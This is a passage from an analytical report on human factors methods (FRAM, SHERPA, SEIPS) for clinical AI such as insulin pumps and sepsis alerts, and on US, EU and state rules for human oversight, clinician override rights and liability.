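Staff worried about accountability. One nurse imagined explaining a death to a coroner after a drug had stopped running, and asked, "Is it good enough to say well the pump didn't tell me?" Other participants pointed out that the pump's electronic log would make incidents easier to reconstruct than relying on memory. But the log would also show exactly when the alarm sounded and how long the nurse took to respond, so it might be used mainly against the nurse unless investigators also examine whether the alarm made sense.

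Developers and regulators were more relaxed about standards. One participant estimated that about 80% of existing practice for medical devices would apply equally to AI. Developers and regulators saw more difficulty with a pump that keeps learning after approval. One proposed answer is to freeze the software and change it only through tested updates. That would also help nurses, who can hardly learn a pump's weaknesses if those keep changing.

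Interviews like these are good at uncovering concerns an engineer might miss, but they can't show how common those concerns are, particularly when only 26 volunteers took part, 17 of them patients or staff of one hospital, and the machine they discussed didn't exist.

### The six recommendations

The project ended with six recommendations, which University of York addresses to developers, healthcare providers and regulators:

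- Developers should consider patients' experience and the effect on their relationship with clinicians.
- Training should help clinicians keep their core skills and teach them the limits of AI.
- Healthcare providers should consider creating specialist AI roles.
- Hazard analysis should cover the whole clinical pathway or system.
- Developers should design for situation awareness, for handover between machine and clinician, and for variation in how people work.
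- Regulators should promote existing good practice and set up an integrated framework for governing AI safety in healthcare.

The fourth and fifth have the most direct support, because the prescription and handover problems both come from the analysis of real work. The case for specialist roles is weaker. An AI nurse specialist could train colleagues and review incidents, but the bedside nurse will still have to take over the pump at night.

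The recommendations also give no measurable targets, such as how quickly a nurse should be able to explain why the pump has handed over. *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a 2021 white paper from the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), doesn't give any either. Its lead author, Mark Sujan, also worked on SAM. The paper sets out eight principles: situation awareness, workload, automation bias, explanation and trust, teamwork between people and AI, training, relationships with patients, and ethics. It makes a sensible case for judging AI as part of a clinical service rather than as a contest between human and machine, but it is explicitly not a how-to guide. The University of York has continued to develop more general guidance, and Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) published version 1.1 of *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in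 Complex Environments (SACE)* in July.

### SEIPS: looking at the whole workplace

The Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) is a broader framework than the other three. Analysts use it to examine how changing one part of a workplace affects the others. The five parts are people, tasks, tools, organisation and environment. The insulin pump is a new tool that changes the nurse's task from setting doses to supervising them. The nurse then needs different skills, so the organisation has to provide training and time for it. The environment also matters, because a nurse who is in a noisy room or behind a curtain at the next bed may miss an alarm that worked well in the laboratory.

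Darla, Miltz and colleagues used SEIPS in a study at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (October 2026). They based their survey and interview questions on the five parts of SEIPS and used the same parts to interpret the answers. In the survey, they asked 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, whether they would trust AI recommendations for different patients.

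| Patient | Clinicians who would trust AI |
|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 75% |
| Deteriorating, on a ward | 47% |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 44% |
| In the emergency department, without a clear diagnosis | 44% |

The drop after the first row is too large to be chance, but the other three figures don't differ significantly from each other. Clinicians seem to have distinguished stable patients from everyone else.

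Darla and colleagues suggest introducing AI first for less seriously ill patients, where trust is highest. That may make adoption easier, but trust is a poor guide to where a tool is useful or safe. In their own interviews, though, five doctors and advanced practitioners who worked through a hypothetical case of septic shock were more open to AI for harder decisions, such as choosing a drug to support blood pressure, than for routine first steps like initial fluids. Five people are too few to be conclusive, but their answers suggest that clinicians' openness to AI depends on the type of decision as well as how ill the patient is.

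### Mock alerts and real ones

The researchers also showed 11 clinicians pairs of alerts that recommended switching from one intravenous fluid to another. Ten preferred an opt-in version, which left them to review the suggestion before choosing it, over an opt-out version. Eight preferred an alert that didn't mention AI.

The alerts were mock-ups, so participants had no patient waiting and did not see the same alert repeatedly through the day. The opt-in and opt-out versions also used different wording, which may partly explain the preference, and everyone saw the pairs in the same order. Several of the researchers work on the trial that supplied the alert, and they acknowledge that this could bias them towards presenting such tools favourably.

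Clinicians may not use the tools they say they prefer. Doctors in Haifa could open Shaked whenever they wanted, and its use fell sharply within a month. An opt-in design suits a choice between two fluids, where the doctor can safely ignore the suggestion. A pump that is losing control of a patient's blood sugar has to interrupt somebody, so an opt-in design would be a bad choice for it.

Leaving out the AI label is harder to defend. All 57 people surveyed rated transparency as important or very important. A clinician who doesn't know that a recommendation came from a model also has less reason to look for the mistakes models make. The interviews suggest that people were tired of the term "AI", but a hospital could put the source in small print instead of removing it.

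SEIPS helped the researchers ask about training and rollout as well as screen design. Of the 22 respondents who had used AI at work, 12 named insufficient training as a barrier and 12 named lack of trust. Darla and colleagues take this as a sign that poor training reduces trust. It might, but these survey answers can't establish cause.

### What the methods cost, and whether they work

| Method | Best at finding | What it took | Likely to miss |
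|---|---|---|---|
| FRAM | Clashes between the tool and everyday work | Roughly monthly meetings and workshops over nine months, led by two experienced analysts | Simple slips, if analysts leave them out as at Derby |
| SHERPA | Errors at particular steps | A detailed breakdown of the task with a doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist | Delays and conflicts in which nobody makes an error |
| SMART | Hazards with no control or no follow-up | A process map and staff to keep the record current | Anything nobody thought to enter |
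| SEIPS | Problems of training, staffing or surroundings | Little as a checklist; two months of surveys and interviews at Emory | Exact errors and how often they happen |

None of these studies tested whether hospitals that use the methods harm fewer patients. The Johns Hopkins simulation comes closest, because its developers used a systems engineering approach and the resulting software did well compared with manual dosing. But a team that automated the arithmetic without the human factors work might have achieved the same error rate.

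Furniss and colleagues accept that analysts may map similar work differently, especially when it is complex. Two teams could therefore study the same pump and list different hazards, and a hospital would have no obvious way to tell which list was better.

A hospital could test a method with fairly few resources by keeping the list of hazards it made before launch and comparing it with the incidents and near misses of the following year. The share of those problems that were on the list would show how much the method found. It wouldn't show how many incidents the analysis had prevented, since a hazard the team fixed should no longer cause any. To measure prevention, researchers could give several teams the same prototype, assign half of them to use FRAM or SHERPA, and compare how nurses performed with the redesigned pumps in a simulation with a loose line and a failed sensor.

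Until somebody does this, the case for the methods depends on the hazards they find. The blocked prescription and the uninformative alarm are serious problems, and fixing them in the design costs far less than recalling a pump. A hospital with little time could start by using SEIPS as a checklist and apply SHERPA to the few steps where an error could badly hurt someone. FRAM seems worth the nine months it takes mainly when a tool changes who orders, gives or checks a treatment.

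## Laws and professional guidance on human oversight of clinical AI

American and European law both rely on clinicians to check clinical AI. In the United States, software that lets clinicians check the basis for its advice can be exempt from medical device regulation. In the European Union, makers of high-risk AI will have to design it so that people can oversee it, but for AI in medical devices that duty does not start until August 2028. Neither body of law clearly gives a nurse the right to refuse a treatment protocol that an alert has triggered.

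### The American test

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software. In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some clinical decision support out of the legal definition of a device. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the agency's official guidance, sets out the four criteria that software must meet to be exempt:

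- **Inputs:** it does not process medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments or body sensors.
- **Information:** it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- **Recommendations:** it supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- **Independent review:** it is meant to let the professional review the basis for its recommendations, and so not rely primarily on them.

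The FDA recommends that makers meet the review criterion by naming the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, explaining in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and showing which of the patient's data are missing. But the agency considers explanations insufficient for urgent decisions because a professional "is unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis for the advice.

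An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, and the FDA lists it as an example. Software that uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration is also a device, partly because the FDA treats repeated readings as a pattern, like a heart trace. The FDA does not intend to regulate software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would if the software predicted a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours.

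Some alerts are harder to classify. At a public briefing in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official explained that a prediction of harm within 24 hours does not always fail the review criterion, and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. Stanford's deterioration alert looks 6 to 18 hours ahead and gives staff two hours to talk. A maker could argue that this is enough time to review the basis for the warning, although the example with hourly readings suggests otherwise. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

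### What changed from 2022

The FDA published the current guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The guidance is final but not binding. It explains how the agency interprets the statute, which has not changed. Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software* reproduces the 2022 version for comparison.

| | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
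|---|---|---|
| Time-critical advice | Fails the recommendation and review criteria | Fails the review criterion |
| Single risk score for a disease | A device | Still fails the recommendation criterion, but the FDA won't enforce device rules if one score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Automation bias | A reason to regulate software that gives one specific answer | A reason to regulate software for urgent decisions |
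| Sepsis alarm | A device | A device |

The FDA's 2022 version applied the time limit to both criteria, and the revision removed it from one. Covington incorrectly describes the limit as having moved from one criterion to the other. The revision mainly helps makers of scores for slower decisions, and makes little difference to an alert that needs a response within minutes.

*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from another law firm, Cooley, criticizes the FDA's reasoning about urgency. It objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the agency supports its concern about automation bias with a single aerospace paper from 2004. That paper is weak evidence, but the concern now has better support. In the Pakistani trial with planted chatbot errors, for instance, AI-trained physicians did much worse when some of the advice was wrong. None of them were handling emergencies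 under time pressure, though, so the trial doesn't test the more specific claim that urgency makes the bias worse.

### What the American test leaves out

A tool can meet the review criterion even if nobody reviews its advice, because the criterion concerns what the software is intended to allow. At the March briefing, the FDA had no specific recommendations on what usability evidence would show that clinicians can review a tool's advice independently, though it may ask for such evidence if it doubts that a tool qualifies. This evidence may matter because doctors in the London sepsis simulation rated explanations as useful but hardly looked at them more when the advice was dangerous.

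If software fails the test, its maker has to meet the requirements for devices, which can include FDA review before sale. This helps protect against bad software, but it doesn't give clinicians more time either, because the FDA regulates products, not the protocols that hospitals attach to them. A hospital can buy an authorised sepsis alert and then require nurses to give fluids whenever it fires.

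Tools that hospitals build as decision support may now count as medical devices. Duke worked with regulatory officials so that Sepsis Watch would count as decision support, but the FDA now uses a sepsis alert as one of its standard examples of a device. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that these models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices.

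The rules for generative AI are also unsettled. LLM-based tools can already qualify for the exemption if clinicians can review the basis for their recommendations. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI devices. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the discussion paper would sort devices by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of an error would be. A system that starts clinical orders by itself would presumably face stricter rules than one that answers a doctor's questions. The discussion paper is not a rule, but the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

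### Article 14 of the European AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts oversight among the requirements for high-risk systems. European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them during use. The maker can build the safeguards into the software or specify steps for the hospital to take. Either way, as appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

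- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system, so that it halts in a safe state

Stopping a sepsis alert is simple, but a drug pump may have no single safe state to halt in.

Article 26 adds duties for the organisation using the system. According to *EU AI Act Human Oversight*, a hospital must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers much of what a clinician needs, and goes well beyond the American test because it applies to the hospital as well as the maker. Neither article mentions time, though a hospital would struggle to show that it supports a nurse who has ten seconds to check an alert. The articles also don't require anyone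 to tell the nurse what happened to the patient.

The article's requirement on automation bias is weak. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be enabled "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the system. Awareness may not help much, since planted errors misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their training. A maker could put a warning on the screen and argue that it had complied.

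It is also unclear how a regulator would show non-compliance with human oversight requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer recognises automation bias. A checklist would be cheap, but it would mostly test paperwork. An experiment with planted errors and real users, like the one in London, would be more informative, and a maker could reasonably run one before selling a tool that recommends drug doses.

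### When Article 14 will apply

Article 14 does not yet bind the makers of clinical AI because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. Lawmakers adopted it on 8 July. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices, and on 2 December 2027 for a separate list of sensitive uses.

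That list includes software that evaluates emergency calls, sets priorities for dispatching ambulances or triages emergency patients. Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alert and a European version of TriageGO could therefore be subject to the rules eight months before a ward sepsis alert is. If a triage tool is also a medical device, its maker will need to work out which date applies.

The delay happened because the official European standards were late. Makers who follow one of these standards can presume that they comply with the matching part of the Act. The standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

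The rules could also change before they apply to devices. The omnibus lets the European Commission limit particular requirements where product law already protects people equally well. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also change how the Act covers medical devices. Article 14 would no longer apply to them directly, and the Commission would instead introduce AI requirements through device law. The proposal is not law, but hospitals planning for 2028 have reason to follow it.

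Organisations that make or use AI have already had a duty concerning their staff's AI literacy since February 2025. They originally had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but the omnibus requires them only to take measures that support its development. For a hospital, this might mean an online course, whereas Article 26 will require competence in the particular high-risk system.

### Protecting the clinician who refuses

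A right to override AI is more useful to a nurse if it comes with protection from punishment. Few US state AI laws provide this protection. Most either require review by a professional or restrict what AI may do.

Texas's Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates, and requires them to tell patients they are using it. California's Assembly Bill 3030 requires hospitals to label clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. The exemption gives busy clinics a reason to record a review, but the law does not set a minimum standard for one. California's Senate Bill 1120 reserves decisions on medical necessity for doctors and other qualified professionals, but it applies to health insurers and does not cover alerts on a ward.

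An older Texas law may protect nurses better than any of these. The state's Occupations Code bars employers from punishing a nurse who refuses to do something that would breach nursing law or the nursing board's rules, provided the nurse gives that reason at the time. The law does not mention AI, but a nurse who believes that fluids would harm a dialysis patient could rely on it whether the order came from software, a protocol or a colleague. Because the protection depends on the nurse's reason, it suits a refusal based on a specific danger better than one based on a general feeling that the alert is wrong.

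The Right to Override Act, a federal bill from Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts that has not become law, would go further. It would require health care organisations to let clinicians override AI outputs and would protect those who do so from retaliation.

Union contracts can fill part of the gap. The New York State Nurses Association announced that the agreements ending its strike at large New York City hospitals in early 2026 included safeguards on AI. One advantage of a contract over a statute is that a nurse can bring a grievance through the union instead of going to court. But a contract covers only the staff who bargained for it, and "safeguards" could range from a seat on a committee to a right of refusal.

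Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require employers to inform, but not consult, staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system to which those staff will be subject. This clearly covers software that assigns shifts, but it is less clear that it covers a sepsis alert, which scores patients rather than staff.

### Guidance for hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on responsible AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. Hospitals would have a much stronger reason to follow the guidance if it were an accreditation standard, because losing accreditation can seriously harm them.

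It has seven parts: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. Four of its recommendations bear directly on oversight:

- **Local testing:** ask the vendor how it tested the tool and whether the results apply to the hospital's own patients, then check.
- **Monitoring:** keep checking performance after launch, and more closely where the tool affects clinical decisions.
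- **Training:** teach staff about the particular tools they use, including their limits.
- **Incident reporting:** share safety events confidentially, for example through a patient safety organisation, so that other hospitals can learn from them.

The first Epic sepsis model's poor results at Michigan suggest that the case for local testing is strong. Incident reporting could help with rare errors, which no single hospital sees often enough to recognise. But a voluntary system will miss many of them, particularly where staff followed bad advice without ever realising it was bad.

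Monitoring could also be too narrow. A hospital might track a model's accuracy every month but not how often nurses wanted to override the model and couldn't.

The main professional statement on AI in intensive care is *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (2025), a consensus of 22 experts led by Maurizio Cecconi, an intensive care doctor in Milan. It calls for AI that supports doctors' judgement instead of replacing it, better testing in real units, common data standards, and AI training for clinicians. It also proposes a "social contract" among clinicians, patients, developers and regulators.

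The organisers chose the group's 22 members for their work in AI, critical care or both. The group agreed its recommendations through repeated discussion, without voting or formally grading the evidence. This is a reasonable way to produce early advice in a fast-changing field, and the paper is open about it. However, readers cannot tell which recommendations had nearly everyone's support, which were compromises, or how much evidence supports each one. The paper is best read as informed opinion about what intensive care units should do, and it cannot show whether a particular safeguard works.

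### One alert under each set of rules

Suppose software flags a dialysis patient for sepsis, as in the Nevada incident that Adam Hart described, and the hospital's protocol requires the nurse to start a large infusion of fluid within 30 minutes. The table shows what the people involved should do under each set of rules.

| Rules | Maker | Hospital | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules, in force | Meet device requirements for the alert | Nothing about the protocol | Nothing |
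| EU AI Act, from August 2028 for devices | Make it possible to understand, disregard and stop the alert | Assign trained overseers with authority and support | Oversee the alert, if assigned to do so |
| Texas state laws, in force | Nothing | Do not punish a refusal that the law protects | Review AI records used for diagnosis; give the reason for refusing |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI, voluntary | Share test results and known limits | Test locally, monitor, train staff and report incidents | Complete training and report problems |
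| Cecconi consensus, advice | Develop the tool with clinicians and test it in real units | Train staff and keep clinicians in charge | Use their own judgement |

The most dangerous part of this arrangement is the link between the alert and the fluid, which the rules for manufacturers barely cover. The software only issued the alert. Someone at the hospital wrote the protocol, perhaps years before the software arrived.

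Even the AI Act might not help the nurse, because Article 14 requires that the assigned overseer be able to disregard the output, but the hospital chooses the overseer. If it names the emergency physician, it could comply while leaving the bedside nurse no power to refuse. It could also argue that the nurse is free to disregard the alert but not the protocol, which contains no AI. To follow the law's purpose, a hospital would name the person who can see the patient and write into the protocol that a nurse's objection pauses the treatment and brings a doctor.

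Pausing treatment is also risky, because most patients with sepsis need prompt care. This is a reason to get a fast response from the doctor, and perhaps to give antibiotics while the doctor decides about the fluid.

### Who answers for a mistake

Supporters of required human review argue that someone must be answerable to the patient. Unlike software, a doctor can lose a licence and can explain a decision to a family. If the law let hospitals rely on the machine alone, each party could blame another, and the patient might struggle to prove who was at fault. The Federation of State Medical Boards took this position in 2024, advising that doctors who use AI remain responsible for their decisions and must apply their own judgement to its output. Review also catches errors, as it did when the London doctors stopped most of the dangerous doses they saw.

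Critics reply that a rule can make clinicians responsible for an AI tool's output without making them able to check it. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied Sepsis Watch, had earlier coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports a related concern that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because they can't see how the system reached them.

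Liability may also discourage clinicians from overriding an AI tool when it is wrong. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public to act as jurors in a hypothetical lawsuit over a missed brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI tool had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had not, compared with 56% when no AI was involved. When jurors also learned how often the tool raised false alarms, the figure fell to about 49%, though the drop was smaller in a second case about cancer. The jurors read short written cases, whereas real juries hear witnesses and deliberate. But the result matches the fear of lawsuits that Duke's nurses heard from emergency physicians, and it gives hospitals a good reason to record their alerts' false alarm rates.

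In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that American provider groups are lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, on the grounds that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have an obvious interest in this outcome, but their argument is sound within limits. A maker can test a model on 200,000 past patients, which a nurse cannot do, but the maker cannot see the dialysis catheter and did not write the protocol.

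The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt, treats software as a product. It allows people harmed by a defect to claim compensation from the maker without proving negligence. They still have to show that the product was defective, which is harder when an alert worked as designed but was wrong about one patient.

The two sides disagree less about whether humans should review AI than about what should happen when that review fails. On urgent decisions, the FDA's reasoning supports the critics. It is unfair to blame professionals for not reviewing the basis for an alert if they were unlikely to have time to do so. The FDA was deciding which software to regulate, not who should pay damages, but the time pressure is the same in both settings.

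Human review preserves accountability when the clinician has enough time, independent information and the authority to reject the AI's output, as a doctor editing a discharge letter at a quiet desk usually does. Even then, reviewers miss some kinds of error, so a missed error does not prove carelessness. Hospitals could make incident investigations fairer by first establishing whether the reviewer could realistically have caught the error, using records of when the alert appeared, what it showed and how many other patients the reviewer had. Investigators would ask why the reviewer missed the error only if the reviewer could have caught it. Otherwise, the hospital would have to examine its protocol and staffing, and the maker would have to examine its software.
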